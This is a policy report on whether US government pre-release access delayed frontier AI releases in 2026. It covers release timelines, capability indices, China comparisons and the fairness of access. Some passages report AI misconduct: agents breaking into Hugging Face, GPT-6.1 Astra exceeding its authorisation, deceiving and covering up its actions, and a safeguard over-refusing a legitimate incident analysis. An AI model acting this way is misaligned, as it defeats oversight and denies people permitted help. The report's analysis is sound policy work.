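The administration had not yet finished its framework for reviewing new models, so neither side had agreed rules to follow. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. The administration had a reason to act before the framework was finished, because the model could otherwise have been released first. But the administration published no criteria for choosing the 20 customers, so a company left out of the preview could not find out why.

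### The waits that companies chose

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The nine-week wait was therefore mostly due to this engineering work.

There is no public sign that the government asked for the April restriction. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and alarmed officials by telling them about a "cyber weapon called Mythos". OpenAI also restricted a cyber model that month. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the company was vetting customers for GPT-5.4-Cyber, including the US intelligence partners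 Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

The wait for GPT-6 Astra is harder to measure. On 7 August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the model would reach its Critical level, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had acknowledged a break-in that OpenAI traced to its own agents. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the warning, first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI had not promised an earlier date, so the public cannot know how much sooner Astra would have come out without the new precautions.

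Those precautions were substantial. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the systems used to develop the model, encryption of its saved copies, monitoring of everything it does, and a behaviour test it must pass before employees can use it. OpenAI also added monitoring for customers' use of Astra with outside tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Most of this work protects against a model that attacks computers on its own initiative. A company would have reason to do it even without government scrutiny, particularly after its agents had broken into another firm.

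Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By December, AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have decided to replace the earlier version instead of repairing it. No report attributes the decision to shelve the release to a government agency.

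Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it. The reason is less clear than for the other restricted launches. It could have been security concerns, a shortage of computing power or an official request, though there is no public evidence of a request.

### Releases without a reported hold

Other models from the same companies were released publicly with no reported delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, within weeks of the argument over Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Neither launch seems to have involved a list of approved customers. A new frontier model evidently did not have to go through a restricted stage in 2026, even after the executive order.

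The most recent example is Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced and released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available to paying individuals and businesses and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2, the version without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, went only to authorised organisations. Organisations can apply through Anthropic's verification programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists.

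This arrangement can let a company avoid delaying a public release. In April Anthropic had a very capable model but no safeguards it trusted enough for public use, so ordinary customers had to wait. Since June it has released a filtered edition to everyone and an unfiltered one to selected customers on the same day. The public gets most of the model's abilities without waiting, but never gets its full cyber abilities.

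A model with a recorded wait of zero days may still have spent a long time in private testing. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian report, says that selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 in preview for some time before November. OpenAI's early testers also had GPT-5.6 long before its official preview. Companies need such partners to find faults but seldom announce when the testing begins, so the published dates probably understate how long a finished model is unavailable to the public.

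### Was the August framework applied?

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework was complete but would not say when companies would start using it, Axios reported. Astra is the best candidate for the first model reviewed under the framework. Altman confirmed on 2 September that the administration had reviewed Astra before its release. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called it productive, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

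That review probably followed the framework, since the framework had been ready for a month. The withheld government emails that cleared trusted partners also continued until 17 September, two weeks after the launch. But Altman did not tell Axios how long the review took, whether the NSA had declared Astra a covered frontier model, or whether officials had approved the businesses that received it first. He also did not blame the review for any delay. The government could have examined the model while OpenAI was building its safeguards, so the review may have added no time.

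It is not clear whether Google put Argon through the framework. The emails end before Argon's announcement, but that may be only because the government searched its records before then. Anthropic promised early access in June, so the government probably did some testing of Fable 5.2, but it is not clear which procedure officials used. The framework's text, which Axios expected to cover confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, might answer these questions, but it is still secret.

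The later White House accord does not seem to have added a waiting period, since none of the December milestones CNA reported requires a company to hold back a model for a set time.

### Did defence contracts play a part?

No report attributes either government-caused wait to a defence contract. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two White House offices asked for the GPT-5.6 preview, and the commerce secretary pressed for it. None of these bodies is part of the Department of Defense (DoD). National security agencies did take part in the wider discussions, since Anthropic says it worked with "relevant national security agencies", among others, on the executive order's approach. They would have examined models or advised on them, which is separate from buying them for military work.

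There is still reason to suspect that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. The DoD had designated the company a supply-chain risk three months earlier, after it refused the military's contract terms. The technical grounds for the order look weak, and officials sent Anthropic a binding directive but only made a request to OpenAI. Export controls would have been an effective way to punish Anthropic further, if the administration wanted to.

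The contract dispute probably did not cause the order against Anthropic, though bad relations may have made officials quicker to compel the company. A grudge over the contract cannot explain why the government restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, since OpenAI had accepted the military's terms and had an agreement to supply classified networks. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls while the dispute was still in court, and Anthropic itself called the order a likely "misunderstanding". Timing is a simpler explanation for why the two companies were treated differently. GPT-5.6 was not yet public, so officials could ask OpenAI to wait, whereas Fable 5 already had users all over the world.

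Military purchases and public access changed independently for most of the year. In April the NSA was testing Mythos while the Pentagon, its parent department, was trying to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, according to Semafor. By then, ordinary customers had been using Fable 5 again for two months.

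## How can outsiders tell whether government access slows releases?

The delay a government causes is the difference between the date a company released a model and the date it would have released it without government involvement. Outsiders can see only the first date. Even the company may have only a rough idea of the second, because companies change their release plans when testing reveals problems. Anyone measuring the delay therefore has to estimate the second date from indirect evidence. That evidence supports a rough range for GPT-5.6's delay, but no estimate of how much the review under Executive Order 14409 delays models in general.

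### When a review adds time

A 30-day review can delay a release by less than 30 days, because it can begin before the company is otherwise ready to release the model. If a review lasts L days and begins s days before that point, the delay is L − s days, or zero if s is larger than L.

| When a 30-day review begins | Delay |
|---|---|
| 40 days before the company is ready | 0 days |
| 20 days before the company is ready | 10 days |
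| On the day the company is ready | 30 days |

The same calculation applies if officials also want trusted partners to have a period of access that the company would not have chosen. With 30 days of government access and six weeks for partners, L is 72, so the company would avoid a delay only by beginning 72 days before it was ready to release. If officials find a flaw that takes ten days to fix, L grows by ten, but those days are not a delay if the company would have found and fixed the flaw before release anyway.

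Axios reported that OpenAI was already talking to officials at least two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, so part of the work on the model ran in parallel. OpenAI says it also spent several weeks testing its safeguards for weaknesses and strengthening the safeguards.

Reviews under the August framework may overlap less with companies' own release preparations. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on Axios' reporting, claims that the framework limits employees' use of a new model during the 30 days. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, reports that the order mentions protections against "insider risk". If the limits keep safety staff from testing the model, the company can't finish its preparations during the review, and the release is delayed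 by the review's full length. If they only stop other employees from using the model for everyday work, they need not affect the release date. Outsiders can't tell which is true because the framework is secret.

### Statements and planned dates

Companies know most about their own plans, but they have reasons not to be fully candid about them. A company that is behind schedule can blame officials, while one that needs officials' goodwill can play down a delay they caused. Levi and colleagues warn that firms that stay out of the voluntary framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. That risk also gives companies a reason not to complain about the framework.

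The statements about GPT-5.6 support different conclusions about whether government access slowed its release. In his June memo Altman called the limited release "not our preferred long term model", which suggests that OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to more people sooner. On the day of the public release he said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Some of the 13 days may have gone into improvements that OpenAI would eventually have had to make. A White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed a "green light", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), but the administration's request could still have caused the wait.

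Planned release dates look more objective, and a leaked date is useful if the company set it before the government intervened. Altman's hope of a public release within a "couple of weeks" does not qualify, because he expressed it after the government's request and had probably already allowed for its conditions.

Planned release dates also slip without any government involvement, and companies tend to be optimistic about them. An outsider who measures the government's effect as the gap between the planned and actual dates will usually blame it for some ordinary delay. In an extreme case, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of its own tests.

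The government delayed GPT-5.6's public release by 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have released it to everyone on 26 June, and not at all if OpenAI would have run the same preview by choice. The delay was probably closer to 13 days, since OpenAI said it disliked the arrangement and attributed it to the government's request. It could also have been longer, because earlier talks with officials could have pushed back the start of the preview.

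Fable 5 is much easier to judge because the government almost certainly caused the whole 19-day interruption. But the interruption came after launch, so it is weak evidence of how long a review before launch would take.

### How much progress is a month worth?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises by 14 × d/365 points during a wait of d days.

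| Wait | Example | Points on the index | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | GPT-5.6's limited preview | 0.5 | 27% |
| 19 days | Fable 5's interruption | 0.7 | 39% |
| 30 days | Longest government access under the order | 1.2 | 61% |
| 72 days | Government access plus six weeks for partners | 2.8 | 147% |

The last column compares each wait with the time a model usually stays on top. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that 17 models led the index after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Suppose a company finishes a model that would lead for 49 days, but waits 30 days to release it while its rivals release theirs on schedule. Its customers then have the best available model for only 19 days. If every company waits 30 days, each lead lasts as long as before but starts 30 days later.

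By this measure, a one-month delay means a small loss of general capability but takes up a large part of a commercial lead. The conversion averages over the many skills in the index, so a customer who needs the model for one of them may lose much more or nothing.

Half a point is also too small to see in the index. Epoch gives GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, a score of 161.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 158.7 to 164.4. That interval covers about five months of progress at the average rate.

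### Release intervals before and after June 2026

An obvious test is whether new models have come out less often since the order. Epoch's dates allow a rough version of it. From September 2024 to 9 June 2026 there were 12 intervals between one record score and the next, ranging from 16 to 104 days, with a median of 52. Fable 5 set the last of these records on 9 June, and no model that Epoch had scored by 1 September, 84 days later, had beaten it. That is longer than any of the ten most recent intervals.

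The long interval between records arose because the summer's new models were not quite good enough to take the lead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1.4 points below Fable 5, so it would not have set a record even if OpenAI had released it to everyone on 26 June. Anthropic's Opus 5, which had no reported hold, also fell just short. These scores don't support the conclusion that the government slowed the frontier.

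The result depends on small differences in score. In Epoch's earlier analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, so there was no new record in June from which to start counting. By September, Epoch had recalculated the scores, and Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7.

More data would help only slowly. The 12 intervals have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 26 days. If government holds lengthened every later interval by 30 days, analysts would need about 12 more intervals to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. Collecting them would take more than two and a half years at the slower pace. If holds added only 13 days, even an unlimited number of later releases would not give analysts that chance, because the average interval before June is too uncertain.

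The intervals between releases also don't reveal the most likely kind of delay. For example, a company might finish a model every 90 days and work on the next one while the last is under review.

- If officials hold only one model for 30 days, it comes out 120 days after its predecessor, and the next follows after only 60. The company is back on schedule.
- If officials hold every model for 30 days, only the first interval is longer. After that a model still comes out every 90 days, so the yearly rate is the same, although the public is always a month behind.
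- If the company can't start work on the next model until the last one is out, each cycle takes 120 days. It releases three models a year instead of four, and a rise of 14 points a year falls to 10.5.

The labs' work on successive models overlaps, so repeated holds probably resemble the second case more than the third. The third could still partly occur if, for example, a company needs income or feedback from one model to build the next. A steady release rate after June 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that reviews cause no delay.

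The same problem affects the more sophisticated method of looking for a bend in the trend, because holding back every release for the same length of time moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope. Epoch AI developed a way to detect when progress sped up, using several measures of capability, and analysts could use it to look for a slowdown. Epoch's trend is also imprecise, since its prediction for 9 July was that the next record would score between 160.0 and 168.3, a range equal to about seven months of progress.

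### Models and countries for comparison

Economists often estimate what would have happened without a policy by looking at a similar case that the policy did not affect. The natural comparison here is between models just above the classified threshold and models just below it. The two groups should be almost equally capable, so if the models above the threshold took three weeks longer to reach the public, the review would be the likely reason.

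Outsiders can't make this comparison because they know neither the threshold nor the models' scores on the government's test. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. If the NSA gets access to all models, there may soon be no strong American model without government access left for comparison.

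A model's general capability is a poor substitute for its secret score. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index and came out two weeks later with no reported hold, perhaps because it was less capable at hacking or because officials had changed their approach. Weaker models can also be held up alongside stronger ones. OpenAI's preview included two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, which do not advance the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. All three became public on 9 July. An analyst who compared Sol with Terra, treating Terra as unaffected, would have found no delay because both waited equally long. A company might also weaken a model's hacking skills to keep it below the threshold, and the models on either side of the threshold would no longer be alike.

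The order does not apply to Chinese developers, so an analyst could check whether they catch up with American releases sooner than before. If reviews delay American models by a month and Chinese ones stay on schedule, the gap between public releases should shrink by a month. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, but it has ranged from four to 14, so a one-month change would be hard to notice.

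It is also too early for this test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July. The first American model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was a little over four months. That is at the short end of the range, but the order can't be the reason, because GPT-5.4 Pro came out three months before Trump signed it. If the average lag holds, Chinese models will match the American releases of June and July 2026 in about January or February 2027, and the comparison will not begin to measure the order's effect until then.

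Freely downloadable models are another possible comparison, because the framework reportedly exempts them. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. It also gives the gap as 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year. These two reasonable ways of measuring the same gap differ by much more than the 30 days in question. For hacking, the skill that the government's test measures, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months.

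Both comparisons probably understate the delay. Once American models are public, developers elsewhere can study them or use their answers as training data. Delaying a release in the United States could therefore slow those developers too and leave the gap between them and American labs unchanged.

The most thorough study of release delays uses a better comparison, but it examines a different policy. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, compares European and US release dates for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. In one of the longer delays, the Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days late, although developers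 there could use the model immediately.

GovAI's method works because the American release date is a good stand-in for when the model would otherwise have been released. By then the model was finished and the company was willing to sell it. When the US government delays a model, the company usually can't release it anywhere, so there is no such date to compare against. GovAI's data also ends just before the order. GovAI judged the most likely reason for each delay from public sources, and that approach would be easier to apply here, but such judgements are open to the same biases as the companies' statements.

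### From internal use to public release

If government access delays releases, companies should be using finished models internally for longer before the public gets them. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, so a long wait was possible well before the government asked for access. For recent models, companies seldom announce when training ended or when employees began using the model.

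*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists what companies and outside testers have disclosed about how long the testers had access before a launch. Miclchen did the research with an AI model and spot-checked it. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, and miclchen warns that the known cases may not be typical. A more complete list could serve as a baseline. At present, an apparent increase in testing time might only mean that companies had begun to report it.

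A longer period of internal use before release would not prove that the government caused the delay. The company might have added its own tests, and the version employees used in March may differ greatly from the one customers get in June. Restrictions on internal use could also shorten the measured gap without the public getting the model any sooner. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the public launch date stayed the same, this wait would shorten the period of internal research use by two weeks.

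### What forecasters and analysts have said

A forecast made before the government became involved could also supply the counterfactual release date, but forecasts of AI releases are not accurate enough. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a combined estimate of 9 March 2027 from 16 participants in October 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 187 days earlier. If Astra counts as GPT-6, the error was more than six times as long as the order's 30-day window. Using this forecast as the counterfactual would lead to the implausible conclusion that government access sped up the release by six months.

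Forecasts made a few weeks before a launch would be more accurate, but by then traders and forecasters may already expect a government hold. A better method would be to ask them for two release dates, one if officials request a limited release and one if they do not. The difference would show how much delay informed people expect a request to cause, but it would not measure the actual delay. No one seems to have published such a pair of forecasts for a frontier model.

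Professional analysts have mostly given warnings instead of estimates. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider adding up to 30 days to their schedules and tell customers to prepare for "possible delays in public availability". This is sensible planning advice, but 30 days is the maximum length of one stage, not a prediction. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* tells corporate technology buyers that the key issue is how the review could affect release cycles and suppliers' plans, but gives no figure.

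*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports the 19-day shutdown and the two-week restricted rollout. Both figures are durations, and the two weeks equal the delay only if OpenAI would otherwise have skipped the restricted rollout.

### Other reasons for a wait

Companies' own safety decisions are the most serious source of confusion, because they happen at the same time as government reviews and often for the same reasons. Sanger (2026) reports that OpenAI ended work on GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed high levels of deception and covered up its actions. If the model had been under government review at the time, an outsider might easily have blamed the review for the cancellation.

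Anthropic's latest pause is larger than any known effect of the order. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News, the company also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gives it six more weeks to reassign staff and protect its models from theft. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, and quotes Amodei as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Either way, a comparison of Anthropic's releases before and after June 2026 will include a pause of at least six weeks that the company says it chose.

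A company that lacks the chips to serve everyone may release a model to a small group of customers first, which looks much like a release restricted at the government's request. GovAI attributes nine of its 68 cases mainly to causes other than regulation, including limited computing power and products that were not ready.

Competition can hide a delay caused by government review, because it pushes companies to release sooner. Meta and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. A company under that kind of pressure might shorten its own final tests to make up for time spent on a review, so its release date would show little or no delay.

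Government policy has changed too often for "after June 2026" to describe one set of conditions. Officials made informal requests in June and had a framework from August. With the White House accord of 29 September, they moved towards what the president called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. A new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that includes the Pentagon's Emil Michael, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its report may lead to another policy change. Each period contains only a handful of major releases.

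### Which disclosures would settle it?

GPT-5.6 is the only launch in 2026 that the government is publicly known to have asked a company to restrict. A single case can't establish whether delays are typical, only that they can happen. Astra went through a government review, but neither the length of the review nor OpenAI's original release date is public. Other models may have been reviewed without outsiders knowing. If those reviews caused no delay, the known cases make the average effect look larger than it is, and outsiders can't correct for this without a list of covered models.

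Five kinds of record would make an estimate possible, and companies or officials could publish most of them after launch.

| Record | What outsiders could learn | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The release date planned before officials became involved | An approximate counterfactual date | Commercially sensitive before launch |
| Dates of the NSA's decision, government access and partner approval | How much the review overlapped with the company's own work | Small once the model is public |
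| Which models were covered and which were not | A comparison group | Hints at the threshold |
| Changes made because of government findings, and the days they took | Time spent on repairs as opposed to waiting | May reveal flaws that are still open |
| The company's own holds and their causes | Delays due to safety tests or computing power | Commercially sensitive |

De Mooy argues that the government can reveal the threshold for a review without revealing how it tests models. For decades, export rules set public limits on encryption strength and computer performance while assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, and she asks for fixed time limits, which would at least cap any delay. The Commerce Department's testing centre could publish the dates of its tests, but it no longer publishes even its findings, and Congress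 began asking why in August, the Associated Press reported.

The planned date is the most valuable of these records and the hardest to trust, because a company could write down an unrealistically early date and later blame the government for the delay. An independent party would need to record the date before the review begins and reveal it after launch. The external auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord could do this, although it is not one of their duties under the accord. Keeping the date sealed until launch might also reduce antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, so companies have reason to be careful about telling competitors their planned release dates.

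With such records, analysts could make a useful estimate from a small number of cases. Suppose the gap between planned and actual release dates has a standard deviation of two weeks, and analysts compare ten reviewed models with ten similar models that had no review. Their estimate of the average delay from review would have a margin of error of about 12 days. They could detect a 30-day delay but not a five-day one.

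## If government access delays a release, who gains and who loses?

A short government delay mainly benefits the organisations that receive the model first and the people they protect. The developer loses sales, and everyone outside the approved group has to wait. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how soon rivals will have an equally capable model, how much defenders can do in a few weeks, whether officials choose the early users fairly, and whether a military customer can judge a model's risks impartially.

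| Group | Possible gain from a hold | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved partners | Early use of the model | Little |
| Defenders who are not on the list | Patches that result from partners' findings | Time to check their own systems with the model |
| Ordinary customers | A period in which attackers lack the model too | Weeks with an older model |
| Foreign customers and allies | The same patches | A longer or less predictable wait |
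| The developer | A lower risk that officials shut the model down later | Sales, and part of its lead over competitors |
| Rival developers | Customers who won't wait | A later chance to study the model |
| Intelligence agencies | Time to prepare, and perhaps secret flaws to use | Little |

### How much does a month help defenders?

TechCentral reports that officials want early access so they can identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model is in wide use. Their concern is reasonable because a release is hard to reverse. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but any exploit already written with it would still work. AISI points out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, permanently lose the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models,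 yet Allen reported that the White House framework covers only closed ones.

Many systems would still be unpatched when a 30-day hold ended, and the hold would protect only against attackers who would use the American model itself. Others can wait for an open model of similar ability, which on AISI's figures comes four to seven months later. Suppose the open model comes after 150 days and officials hold the closed one for 30. Approved partners have 150 days to prepare with the closed model, while a hospital security team without early access has 120, unless the hold also slows the open model's developers.

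In June, OpenAI said that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, among others. It accepted a short preview as the surest way to a broad release, but said the process should not become "the long-term default". Officials could reply that a public release also helps attackers. This reply is stronger the more quickly attackers can get past the model's safeguards.

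Defenders can also lose out when full cyber abilities are reserved for approved users, because a company may need them on the day someone attacks it. When Hugging Face was broken into in July, it asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards mistook the request for hacking, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The American model had already been released, so this was not a case of delay.

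### The June letter

On 14 June, two days after an export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, security experts, executives and academics published a letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos led the group, according to SC Media. The signatories included people from Adobe, NVIDIA, Zoom and Johns Hopkins University. Defense One (2026) counted more than 30 signatories and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) counted more than 100, probably because people kept signing.

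The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the jailbreak allowed only secure code review and, like Anthropic, argued that other public models could do the same. They also called the order unilateral disarmament of Western cyber defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

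These claims are in tension, because if other models could do the same work, attackers gained little from Fable 5 but defenders also lost little when it went offline. The signatories could answer that even a small loss to defenders was unjustified if the order made nobody safer.

The letter is weaker evidence against a hold before release, because it concerned a model that customers were already using. Some signatories also disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but iTnews reports that they agreed any controls should be based on scientific evaluation, democratic rule-making and transparency.

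In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the commerce secretary whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried the department, and whether it had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Officials should answer these questions before they hold back an unreleased model, since a hold offers almost no protection if attackers can already download a model with the same capability.

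### Would a delay let China catch up?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House adviser David Sacks called it "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Besides the June holds, he blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He favours what he calls "permissionless innovation", with measures against particular risks.

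The results he cited were real. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). It also came third on a broader index of intelligence, according to TNW, a technology news site. Brookings describes surprise in Washington and Silicon Valley at how much smaller the gap with China was than people had thought.

But K3 does not show that the June holds helped China. Both American models were back on sale before Moonshot announced K3, and Moonshot had almost certainly done much of the training before the holds began. The commentator thezvi sees a recurring pattern in *On Kimi K3*, in which a Chinese model does well on one impressive benchmark and people declare that America has lost its lead.

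K3 was much further behind in hacking, the skill that the government's review is meant to measure. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and the Commerce Department's testing centre tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and on The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

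| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control over what code runs | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network, so by this measure K3 was about five months behind. The testers call their results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

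Estimates of China's overall AI lag depend on what people measure. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The Commerce Department's centre placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) took effect.

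The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This could describe the same situation, because a 3 percent gap equals six months of progress if the best score rises by about half a percent a month.

80,000 Hours reports that Sacks has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If the lead in public releases is six and a half months, a 30-day hold on every American model would shorten it once, by about 15%. The underlying technical lead would shrink less, or not at all. If the lead were only two months, the same hold would halve it, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

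Chinese companies could still win customers during the hold, but they face limits too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it lacked the computing capacity. Moonshot plans to publish the model's weights, which would let other companies serve those customers.

It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy people who share Sacks's worry. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Without one, Qian warns, "get ahead first" can defeat any proposal to slow down. This is a fair criticism of using competition to reject every delay, but it doesn't show that a particular delay is harmless.

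### Foreign customers and allies

The June order treated allies and adversaries alike, and US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Asked about Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI, a State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", but did not say how soon allies would get new models.

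Allies still had no public answer four months later. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the secret framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. That uncertainty may be a bigger problem than the wait itself for allied banks and ministries, which can plan for a delay of known length.

Five Democratic senators warned on 3 August that foreign governments and companies might adopt Chinese models as a precaution. They noted in their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and other news may have moved this one. The senators also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to suggest that American labs may make their models too cautious because they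 fear the government. They gave no evidence that government pressure had caused the refusal in the Hugging Face case.

Price explains the known cases of switching better than delays do. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a test in which several models built the same online coffee shop. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with K3 and $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. A delay of a few weeks would matter little to a customer like him, though it could matter to a foreign hospital or power company that can't risk losing a service overnight.

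### Is it fair for officials to pick the customers?

The roughly 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had 13 days to build products with the model and check their own software before most of their competitors could. Altman objected to the government choosing them. Selection by OpenAI alone would also have favoured some companies over others, but a company that OpenAI turns away can try Google or Anthropic, whereas officials could exclude it from every American lab's previews.

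Giving some companies early access is easy to defend. If Microsoft gets a model early and uses it to patch its software, hundreds of millions of people benefit without using the model themselves. Officials may also know which organisations foreign hackers are targeting. A fair list would therefore give priority to partners that protect many others. Outsiders can't tell whether officials follow this principle, because the names and the selection criteria are secret.

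Small firms have particular reason to worry about missing out on access. A security company with ten employees may be excellent at finding flaws, but neither the labs nor the White House is likely to have heard of it. No published figures show how many small firms have asked for access or how many of them officials have turned down.

Small AI developers have a similar problem. The Cato Institute points out that they had no say when the largest companies agreed to the September accord, though it may become the standard by which courts judge everyone. It also notes that the accord sets out the companies' duties without limiting how the government may punish them. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it considers this "ripe for abuse".

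The senators' letter contains a practical remedy. The senators asked the administration to explain how companies are notified, how they can present technical evidence, how long decisions take and how to appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing. A full appeal would be too slow in an emergency, but the senators allow for emergency action if it is also governed by standards.

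Anthropic lost the most from the June order, but Axios reports that it had proposed a law allowing the government to block models that fail independent safety tests. That law would give officials more power than the voluntary order does, but companies would know which test they had to pass.

### Capabilities the public cannot use or inspect

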